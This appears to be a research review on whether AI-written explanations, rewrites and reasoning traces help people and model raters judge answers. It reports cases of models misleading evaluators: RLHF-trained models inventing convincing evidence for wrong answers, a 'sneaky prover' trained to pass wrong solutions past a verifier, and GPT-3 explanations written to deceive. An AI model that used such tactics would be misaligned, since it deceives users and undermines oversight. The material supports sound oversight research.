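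In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to write answers that scored well on a measure of human preference, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer. After the training, false acceptances (wrong answers judged correct) rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming tasks. The models had not become better at either task, so it's less likely that false acceptances rose only because the easy mistakes were gone and harder ones remained.

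Zhu and colleagues also compared seven models and reported that the most accurate ones made the mistakes that were hardest to spot. This is difficult to judge because strong models make so few mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 got 98.5% of the competition problems right, which leaves about three mistakes per 200 questions, probably on problems that the small models used as raters couldn't solve either. There are also exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which was right 90.3% of the time and had the highest score of all seven models on these problems.

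### Rewording alone

The researchers had Tulu rewrite the solutions of three small models to see whether this would make the explanations easier to check. The table shows the range of changes in balanced verifiability. The factual questions come from MMLU, a set of academic multiple-choice questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.

| Rewrite | GSM8K | MATH500 | Factual questions |
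|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −0.047 to −0.017 | −0.010 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.037 |
| More formal wording | −0.040 to −0.015 | −0.003 to +0.028 | −0.011 to +0.029 |
| Simpler wording | −0.080 to −0.058 | −0.017 to +0.020 | −0.011 to +0.043 |
| Stating disagreements | +0.027 to +0.083 | +0.024 to +0.061 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| Marking checked claims | Not tested | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

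The instructions for numbered steps specified one calculation, factual claim or deduction per step, which is close to what a designer of step-level explanations would want. On GSM8K, numbering the steps made results worse for all three models. For one model, raters caught 56% of the wrong answers they had accepted without an explanation when they saw the original explanations, but only 38% when they saw numbered steps. On the competition problems, numbering helped raters catch somewhat more wrong answers, but for two of the three models it also made them reject more right ones.

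The losses may be partly because the instructions also told Tulu to write out any step the original had skipped, without changing the conclusion. If a wrong solution had a gap, Tulu had to fill it with something that led to the wrong answer, and the result may have looked more complete than the original. As a small model, Tulu might also have changed the reasoning by accident. The paper describes no check that the rewritten solutions still contained the original mistakes.

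Simpler wording did worst on GSM8K. It removed filler and repetition but was supposed to keep every step and number. Perhaps the repetition had given raters a second chance to notice mismatched figures. People might react differently, because shorter text takes less effort to read.

The researchers also rewrote the explanations in which a model was least confident so that they expressed doubt, varying the share rewritten from none to all. They measured confidence in three ways: the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, a confidence score it reported, and the probability it assigned to its answer being true. If the method worked, hedging only some of the explanations should have given the best result. But in most cases hedging all or none was best, and the gain was typically below 0.02.

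Hedging can inform a reader only if the model is less confident when it is wrong and its words reflect that confidence. Zhu and colleagues think hedging fails on the first condition, because models often can't detect their own errors. The second condition is also doubtful. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that models have trouble using different expressions of certainty for different levels of confidence, and that the same expression reflects different levels of confidence in different tasks.

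Choosing among ready-made solutions didn't reliably help either. When the researchers picked whichever of five solutions the model rated most likely to be correct, one model's accuracy on the competition problems rose by 4 points, but its balanced verifiability fell by 0.050. Picking the solution with the most steps raised balanced verifiability for all three models on these problems, but lowered it for two of them on a harder set of academic questions.

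### Stating where solutions disagree

In the rewrite that worked on mathematics, which Zhu and colleagues call reflect-and-rephrase, a model first compares the solution with several other solutions to the same problem. It notes where they differ, which version seems more reliable and which steps may be wrong. It then rewrites the original solution to show these doubts, without mentioning the other solutions or changing the answer.

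In the printer problem, suppose that the original solution counts the two-minute jam as running time and gives 120 pages, while most of the alternatives give 96. The rewrite might look like this:

> The printer runs for 5 minutes, jams for 2 and runs for 3 more, which makes 10 minutes. This counts the jam as running time, which may be wrong. If the printer doesn't print while jammed, the printing time is only 8 minutes. At 12 pages per minute, 10 minutes gives 10 × 12 = 120 pages.

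A reader now knows which decision to check. The score rose in all six comparisons on mathematics, by 0.024 to 0.083. For Tulu's solutions on GSM8K, raters caught 61% of the wrong answers they had initially accepted, up from 42%, and accepted slightly more of the right answers.

Expressions of doubt might have influenced the model raters more than they would influence people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* reports an experiment that added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing their content. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one model's correct answers without the added doubt, but only 73.7% with it. Nine human judges were almost equally accurate without the doubt (87.3%) and with it (87.0%), but they had a reference answer, so they didn't need to use the wording as a clue. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that even strong, more recent model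 judges are swayed by other features, such as an answer's length or position, although much less than GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

In mathematics, the raters seem to have learned something from the disagreements about which answers were wrong. A general dislike of hedging probably doesn't explain the gains, because it would also have made raters reject more right answers, and they mostly didn't. Hedging every explanation also gave much smaller gains.

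In the closest user study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. The researchers suggest detecting inconsistencies automatically and highlighting them. Reflect-and-rephrase does something similar, but finds inconsistencies by comparing several solutions instead of looking within one.

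The method can't reveal a mistake that all the solutions share. This may be why it failed on factual questions, where it lowered Tulu's TruthfulQA score by 0.069. If a model has learned a common misconception, its alternative answers may repeat it and make the misconception look well supported. On mathematics, a designer who already has several solutions could also take a majority vote, which often replaces a wrong answer with a right one. Stating the disagreement would then be most useful when the vote is close.

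### Marking checked claims

For factual questions, the researchers turned to a stronger model. Tulu lists the claims in an explanation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges each one as correct, incorrect or impossible to verify. Tulu then rewrites the explanation with a visible note beside every claim that didn't pass. The earlier answer about the Hubble telescope might begin:

> The Hubble Space Telescope was launched in 1992 (NOTE: the launch was in 1990).

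This method, which Zhu and colleagues call oracle-rephrase, raised the score in all six comparisons on factual questions, by 0.026 to 0.086. Much of the gain came from raters catching wrong answers they had first accepted. For Tulu on MMLU, raters caught 59% of wrong answers with the notes, compared with 40% before. The notes seldom made raters much worse at judging right answers.

The "oracle" checker, Claude Sonnet 4.5, can make mistakes despite its name, and the paper doesn't report how accurate its notes were. The checker also sees the question and the full response, so it can work out the answer and reveal it to the rater through its notes, which makes the gain less surprising. It is also unclear why a user would want the weaker model's answer if a model that can correct it is available. The notes would be more useful with sources, since the reader could then check the launch date herself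 instead of trusting a second model.

### Does presentation matter without new information?

Zhu and colleagues conclude that changing how an explanation is presented doesn't help raters catch errors unless the information in it also changes. Their results support this for static text and small model raters. Those results don't refute the gains in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where students identified the faulty step 85% of the time with an interactive graph and 66% with plain text.

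The plain text in that experiment was already a list of numbered steps, so the graph was compared with the same format that failed here. None of the rewrites included a graph, colours, a panel of facts or a way to move through the steps. Zhou and colleagues could hardly measure false alarms, but numbering could easily be useless while other kinds of display help.

Model raters are also a poor test of features meant to save readers effort. A person may forget a figure from step 2 by step 4, or skim the middle of a long paragraph, whereas a model receives the whole text at once. In this study, the model also had to answer with a single yes or no, so it could not write out a check of each numbered step.

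Experiments show that an explanation's layout can change people's judgments even when it adds no information about whether the answer is right. These changes are not always improvements. When Nguyen and colleagues coloured the facts in a solution, students accepted more wrong answers.

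## Training models to write solutions that people can check

The rewrites in Zhu and colleagues' study didn't change the original model, but developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a large model for correct solutions that a much smaller model could recognize as correct. People judged these solutions about as accurately as those the model wrote before training. When the reward depended only on the answer, people made nearly twice as many errors in judging the solutions. But the model trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than the one rewarded only for correct answers.

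### The helpful prover, the sneaky prover and the verifier

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI adapted a game that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021 for yes-or-no questions. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to problems whose answers the researchers know. A small model, the verifier, scores each solution by how likely it is to be correct. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, but the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

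The prompt determines whether the prover acts as the helpful prover or the sneaky prover. In both roles, it is rewarded for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the helpful prover's solutions must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be wrong.

One of the problems says that Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. How old is the father? The answer is 45. The prover writes several solutions, and the researchers subtract the average score from each solution's score. The table applies their reward formula to four solutions with invented scores:

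| Solution | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 = 9 and 5 × 9 = 45, clearly set out | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| 45, with muddled steps | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 × 5 = 15 and 5 × 15 = 75, clearly set out | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 + 5 = 8 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The prover loses a full point for a solution that scores below average, even if its answer is right. In this example, the helpful prover loses more for the muddled 45 than for the convincing 75. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect the two roles developed different writing styles, so the verifier could learn to recognize the style instead of the errors.

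In each round of training, the researchers train a new verifier on right and wrong solutions, then train the prover against it. They add the sneaky prover's solutions to the next verifier's training set, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky solutions to the Shawna problem changed between training rounds. In round 1, the prover correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it gave Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic in round 3 is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to see that Shawna is three times Aliya's age, not five times.

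Ideally, the helpful prover always writes correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and no similar model can write a wrong solution that the verifier accepts. Kirchner and colleagues prove that the game has a certain kind of stable outcome exactly when this ideal is possible. Their proof assumes a prover that can produce any output, so it doesn't guarantee that real training will reach the ideal. In practice, training worked poorly when the verifier was as large as the prover or had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power.

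### What happened when people checked the solutions

In the main human test, 75 contractors judged solutions to grade-school problems. They had 45 seconds per solution and could not use scratch paper or a calculator. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four people who did no better than chance.

When OpenAI researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer, often solved the problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People took longer to judge these solutions and, according to OpenAI, made nearly twice as many errors as they did with solutions from a less heavily trained model.

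People judged solutions faster and more accurately with each round of the prover-verifier game. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written derivations. So the game kept solutions as checkable as they were at the start, but no more so, while the model improved.

Kirchner and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it's unclear how much false acceptances changed. The extra errors people made after the model was trained only for right answers could include many false alarms, since a reader may well reject a correct solution that she can't follow. The scoring may have added to these, because the researchers told people to judge the whole solution but defined a correct solution as one with the right final answer. Someone who rejected a solution with nonsensical reasoning and the right final answer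 would apparently have been marked wrong.

According to the abstract, people also became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Because those solutions are meant to be wrong, this suggests that people accepted wrong solutions more often. But the result comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected it. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed.

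### The cost in accuracy

Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write solutions that people can check. Training with the prover-verifier game improved accuracy about half as much as training for right answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the model trained to be checkable solved about 60% of the problems, while the model trained only for right answers solved 80%.

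The checkable model's lower accuracy can cancel out its benefit to a checker. Suppose people misjudge 20% of solutions from the model trained only for right answers and 10% of those from the checkable model, with the same error rates for right and wrong solutions. The last column shows an imaginary model that is both accurate and checkable.

| Per 100 problems | Trained for right answers | Trained to be checkable | Both |
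|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers from the model | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong answers the checker accepts | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Right answers the checker accepts | 64 | 54 | 72 |

The checkable model makes twice as many mistakes, so the checker accepts just as many wrong answers even though her error rate is halved. She also ends up with fewer right answers. The error rates are invented, but the number of false acceptances stays the same whenever the model's error rate doubles and the checker's halves. Checkable solutions would be much more useful if they didn't make the model less accurate.

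### Training on human approval

Wen and colleagues found that training models on human approval led people to accept more wrong answers. They gave their models two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes, with access to the story, to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own tests.

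For the stories, the reward came from another model trained to predict human judgments. The researchers trained one version on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another on their general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest available tests, because students in a pilot had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task | Reward | False acceptances before | After |
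|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Predicted verdict on the argument | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories | Predicted general preference | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These rates cover only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder problems can't explain the rise, as they might with balanced verifiability. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. One faulty program passed all four of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set.

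In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll describe serious problems with the story experiment. The training software cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

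Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general-preference reward, a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but it had barely changed in the original experiment. They didn't repeat the human study, so false acceptances might still have risen. They also found that the software had cut off about 30% of the problems in the programming experiment, which they didn't rerun.

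Wen's team replies in another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that people often don't have time to check an answer against a long document either. That fairly describes some real training, but the story results then show what can happen when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and they may exaggerate the usual effect of training on human approval.

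### Why the two results are compatible

In the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover lost points for convincing wrong solutions, and the next verifier learned from the sneaky prover's wrong solutions. In Wen and colleagues' story task, by contrast, a convincing argument could earn a high reward whether or not its answer was right. The model that assigned the rewards also stayed the same, so any misleading technique that earned a high reward kept earning one.

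Rewarding only right answers avoids much of this harm but doesn't make a solution easy to check. When Wen and colleagues tried it, false acceptances rose much less than with the approval rewards. But the training hadn't rewarded good explanations, and people often found the arguments about stories unconvincing and said they were unsure. Kirchner and colleagues used the same kind of reward to train the model whose arithmetic solutions became unintelligible.

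Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding only high verifier scores, while still retraining the verifier each round. People's accuracy didn't change significantly, which might suggest that retraining the verifier isn't enough without a reward for correctness. But this result comes from the same flawed pilot as the result on sneaky solutions.

### Solving first and explaining afterward

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve a problem and a second could turn its reasoning into a readable solution. Kim and Lee tested this by training a solver only to get the right answer, then leaving it unchanged while they trained a translator to rewrite its solutions.

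The translator also has two roles. The faithful translator has to keep the solver's answer and write a convincing solution for it. The sneaky translator sees the true answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. A small verifier scores both, and the researchers retrain it between rounds as before.

| Model | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
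| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. The ordinary game did much worse here than in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment. Kim and Lee suggest this may be partly because their prover had to write its solution without reasoning first. They also used small, old models (Llama 2 and Qwen2), so the size of the gap may not be the same with current ones.

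Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people. They observed that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but neither change guarantees that people will catch more errors. In Zhu and colleagues' study, numbered steps and simpler wording both made it harder for model raters to judge solutions to grade-school problems.

The translator might even make wrong answers more convincing. The solver gets 43% of the problems wrong, and the faithful translator has to keep its answer even then. On these problems, Kim and Lee's formula penalises a high score instead of rewarding it. But with the four attempts they used per problem, the penalty for a convincing defence of the wrong answer is at most about 1.7 points, while the penalty for a below-average score is 2 points. The translator therefore loses less by making the wrong answer look convincing than by making it look doubtful.

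A translation is also a post-hoc explanation, because it is written after the solver has settled on an answer. When Kim and Lee call a translation faithful, they mean only that it gives the same answer as the solver. Its steps can be completely different from the solver's. That matters little to someone who only wants to check the answer, but it makes the translation a poor guide to how the solver reached that answer.

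Kirchner and colleagues' experiment still seems to be the main human study of prover-verifier training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) cites it as evidence that the method helps human raters. Results from other studies of legibility may not be comparable because researchers measure it differently. According to *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), some measure how well weak verifiers reject bad answers, while others ask AI judges or people whether they can follow the reasoning.

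## Reasoning shown to people who cannot check the answer

Most participants in the experiments so far could have solved the problems themselves in a few minutes. But people also ask models questions they cannot work out themselves, and then they may have only the explanation to judge the answer by. In a 2026 experiment on false trust, people judged AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems. Those who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only arguments for it, but they also accepted fewer right ones. The two-sided format may therefore have made people more cautious without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

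### Problems beyond the reader

The researchers took problems from JEEBench, a collection based on the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, and recruited people online who lacked expertise in the subjects. The difficulty of the problems was the main obstacle to checking. One problem asks for the integral of x² cos x ÷ (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2, which is π²/4 − 2. Someone who has never studied calculus can't check that, however clear the working is. The researchers assumed that participants didn't use outside tools, and acknowledge that some may have known how to solve a problem.

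Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment. The percentages fit groups of 24 or 25 people, with each group seeing one format:

| Format | What people saw besides the problem and the answer |
|---|---|
| Answer only | Nothing |
| Reasoning trace | The model's full reasoning |
| Summary | The trace, condensed by a separate model to under 250 words |
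| Post-hoc explanation | Up to 250 words on why the answer is correct |
| Both sides | Up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct, and as many on why it might not be |

For the post-hoc explanation, a model received only the problem and the answer and was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judged correctly | d′ |
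|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 0.57 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 0.39 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. The paper's own accuracy figures differ by up to 1.3 points. The researchers call the first column "correct judgment" and the second "misjudgment". They also report "false trust", which in their breakdowns is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. By that definition, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation (47%) and lowest when they saw both sides (41%).

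### Persuasive and informative explanations

A persuasive explanation makes people more likely to accept an answer, while an informative one widens the gap between how often they accept right and wrong answers. When half of the answers are wrong, accuracy depends only on this gap, so an explanation that raises both rates equally leaves accuracy unchanged. For example, if showing an explanation with the answer, rather than the answer alone, raised acceptance from 60.4% to 74.4% for right answers and from 54.2% to 68.2% for wrong ones, people would still judge only 53.1% of answers correctly.

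The post-hoc explanation came closest to this. It raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4, so it was mostly persuasive and perhaps slightly informative.

The researchers conclude that both post-hoc explanations and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. Their figures don't support this for traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. They also say that only the two-sided format led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than when they saw the answer alone, but the summary did this too.

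Any of the gains in accuracy could be due to chance. People were more accurate with either the trace or both sides than with the answer alone, but if we treat the judgments as independent, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

Participants who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 46.7% of answers correctly when shown only the answer, which is no better than chance. They did better with a post-hoc explanation (51.2%), a two-sided explanation (56.7%), a summary (57.0%) or a trace (58.9%). Among participants who thought they could solve the problem with more time, the two-sided explanation did best, at 64.0% compared with 47.4% for the answer alone. These subgroups are small, but the results give no reason to think that traces are especially dangerous for people who can't solve the problem themselves.

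### Explanations that people found helpful

There is better evidence of persuasion without information among people who liked what they read. After judging each answer, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached it. The published percentages make it possible to work out what people accepted when they said yes:

| Format | Rated helpful | Right answers accepted when rated helpful | Wrong answers accepted when rated helpful |
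|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | 56.5% | 89% | 84% |
| Summary | 64.0% | 83% | 71% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 83.0% | 79% | 60% |
| Both sides | 72.4% | 73% | 45% |

People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 53% of right answers and only 22% of wrong ones. Traces may therefore have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones mainly when people found them unhelpful. One speculative explanation is that a model that goes wrong on a hard problem often writes something confused. The ratings are also hard to interpret because people gave them after deciding whether to accept the answer, and accepting it may have made them more inclined to call the explanation helpful.

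The researchers find it ironic that people rated the post-hoc explanation as the best guide to how the model had reached its answer, because the model that wrote the explanation was never given the original reasoning.

### Why arguments on both sides might help

If a model will defend any answer on request, the existence of a defence is not evidence that the answer is correct. A reader who sees arguments for both sides can compare them, which is useful if the model tends to find better arguments for the true side.

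In the integral problem, the AI's answer was right. The case for it covers the symmetry of the function and then the integration. The case against it lists possible mistakes, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for one intermediate result, which would change the answer to π²/4 + 2. It contains no claim that the solution makes this mistake. A reader who can't do the integral might still notice that all the objections are hypothetical.

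People who saw the two-sided format and people who saw only the answer both accepted about 57% of the answers, so the format didn't make people more sceptical overall. But those who saw both sides accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. If that difference is real, the format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

People who saw both sides were mostly just more cautious than people who saw a reasoning trace. Those who saw a trace accepted 64.5% of the answers and told right from wrong about as well. If 50 of every 100 answers were wrong, replacing the trace with both sides would prevent about 3.5 acceptances of wrong answers and cause about 3.5 more rejections of right ones. That is a good trade if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. If only ten of the 100 answers were wrong, it would prevent less than one acceptance of a wrong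 answer and cause more than six extra rejections of right ones.

### Two-sided explanations or the original passages

An earlier experiment on factual claims found the same trade-off. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people recruited online to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a game and were written to fool its players, so they were hard to judge from general knowledge.

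The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and the third saw an explanation by ChatGPT with its verdict. The fourth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. The fifth saw the Wikipedia paragraphs and the same explanation as the third group. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, worked from the same paragraphs and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

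| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations on both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

With the one-sided explanation, people did worse than guessing on claims that ChatGPT got wrong. They spent about as long on those claims as on the others, which suggests they didn't notice anything wrong. Overall, they were about as accurate as people who read the paragraphs (74% and 73%), but took 1.01 minutes per claim instead of 2.53.

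The two-sided format removed much of the overreliance. It raised people's accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong but lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right, and both differences were statistically significant. At these rates, showing both sides would improve overall accuracy only if the model was right less than 60% of the time.

When people saw a one-sided explanation, their judgments matched 87% of ChatGPT's right verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones. When they saw both sides, their judgments matched 73% and 44%. The d′ score, which measures how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones, was about 0.74 with one side and about 0.76 with both. So people who saw both sides followed the model less, but they were no better at recognizing when it was wrong.

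Si and colleagues also asked people how they had decided. Of those shown explanations for both sides, 41.8% based their judgment on which argument was stronger. Another 26.9% found that the two explanations agreed, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the side it was given. This agreement was a useful clue, but a more capable model might remove it by arguing well for either side.

ChatGPT could already write a plausible explanation for a false claim in some cases. One claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, when he actually ranked fifth. The explanation against the claim gave the correct rank, while the one in favour stated that he was third and cited Wikipedia. Someone who doesn't follow baseball has no way to choose between them.

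People could have answered such a question from the paragraphs if the paragraphs included the ranking. People who read them did about as well as those who saw both sides when ChatGPT was wrong, and somewhat better when it was right, although neither difference was significant. Adding the one-sided explanation to the paragraphs didn't significantly improve accuracy, and people still took 2.7 minutes per claim. The researchers conclude that reading the paragraphs is slower but more reliable.

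### Sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* compared explanations with links to sources in a much larger experiment. Each of the 308 participants, all American adults, got eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An invented AI system called Theta answered half of the questions wrongly. Participants could open Theta's links but were told not to search the web themselves.

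| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People who saw only the answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

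The researchers asked ChatGPT to justify both the right answer and the wrong answer to each question. Participants rated how well each response justified its answer on a seven-point scale. When responses had no sources, participants rated the two kinds of explanation almost equally, with an average of 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

Sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link still gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. People chose whether to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. This was a favourable test, since the researchers had checked that the sources were real and relevant.

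Readers who can't check a fact can sometimes still notice that an explanation contradicts itself. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation gave the population as 213 million out of about 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People still agreed with 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Because there were only three such questions, some of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

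Si's participants also used self-contradiction as a clue. Of those who correctly overruled a wrong one-sided explanation, 40.7% said that it contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then said that he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a Bronx cemetery.

### Explanations written to deceive

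The false explanations in those experiments represented unintentional errors. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied what could happen if someone used a model to mislead people about the news. In the experiment, 589 people each rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI verdict and could change their rating. About half of the participants saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

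A preprint of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports that a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because false claims are more novel or emotional. A simpler possibility is that ratings had more room to move in the misleading direction. Someone who already gives a true headline a 4 can move up by only one point but down by three. This comparison therefore doesn't show that the deceptive explanations were better arguments.

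People who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers weren't significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Participants who thought they knew a headline's topic well were slightly more likely to believe a false headline when it came with a deceptive explanation.

The preprint also covers a separate group who rated trivia, and one of its examples shows how easily labels can be wrong. It treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and labels an explanation that the box is painted bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The published results on headlines don't include the trivia group.

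Deceptive explanations worked less well when they were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict didn't follow from them. For example, if a false headline says that a company is about to close its factory, an explanation that the company's profits fell last year is invalid, because companies with falling profits often keep their factories open. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower with invalid explanations than with valid ones (p = 0.02). For true headlines, the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). One sentence in the preprint says that invalid explanations increased belief in false headlines, but the negative coefficient and the paper's conclusion both indicate a decrease.

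Danry and colleagues take this as a reason to teach people logic. Teaching logic would help with the argument about profits, but not with an explanation based on an invented announcement of the closure, because that argument is logically valid.

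## Full reasoning, summaries and the timing of display

A product can show a model's full reasoning trace or a short summary, and can display it before the answer, beside it or only on request. In the largest experiment on these choices, summaries made people trust the AI more but didn't help them solve more problems, and people who saw full traces solved fewer. A much smaller study found no effect of timing. In a third set of experiments, written explanations helped greatly with verbal logic but not with picture puzzles, although something other than the kind of task may explain the difference.

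### Full traces and summaries

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 US adults ten logic questions in the style of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), each with an AI chat beside it. They registered their predictions in advance. One question quotes Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and asks which of five statements parallels it most closely. The best answer is presumably the statement that jumbo shrimp may not be very big, because it also describes something that lacks the quality in its name.

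Participants had to consult the AI at least once per question and could then ask it anything they liked before choosing their own answer. Each person used one of three versions of the chat:

| Version | What the chat showed | Model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The final answer | GPT-5 | 187 |
| Summary | A short summary of the reasoning, then the answer | GPT-5 | 189 |
| Full trace | The whole trace, then a button that revealed the answer | gpt-oss-20b | 183 |

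GPT-5 gives users only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers took full traces from gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that shows them. They chose questions on which both models scored five out of ten, so that neither would give more accurate advice.

| Average | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participant's own estimate of that score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
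| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting the chat was (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |

Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points (p = 0.011) and left scores almost unchanged. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.4 questions to a gain of about 0.2, so a substantial benefit is unlikely. The model was wrong on half of the questions, so people had no good reason to trust it more.

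Full traces also raised trust (p = 0.030), but people who saw them answered 0.72 fewer questions correctly than people who saw only the answer (p < 0.001). Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both kinds of reasoning would improve scores.

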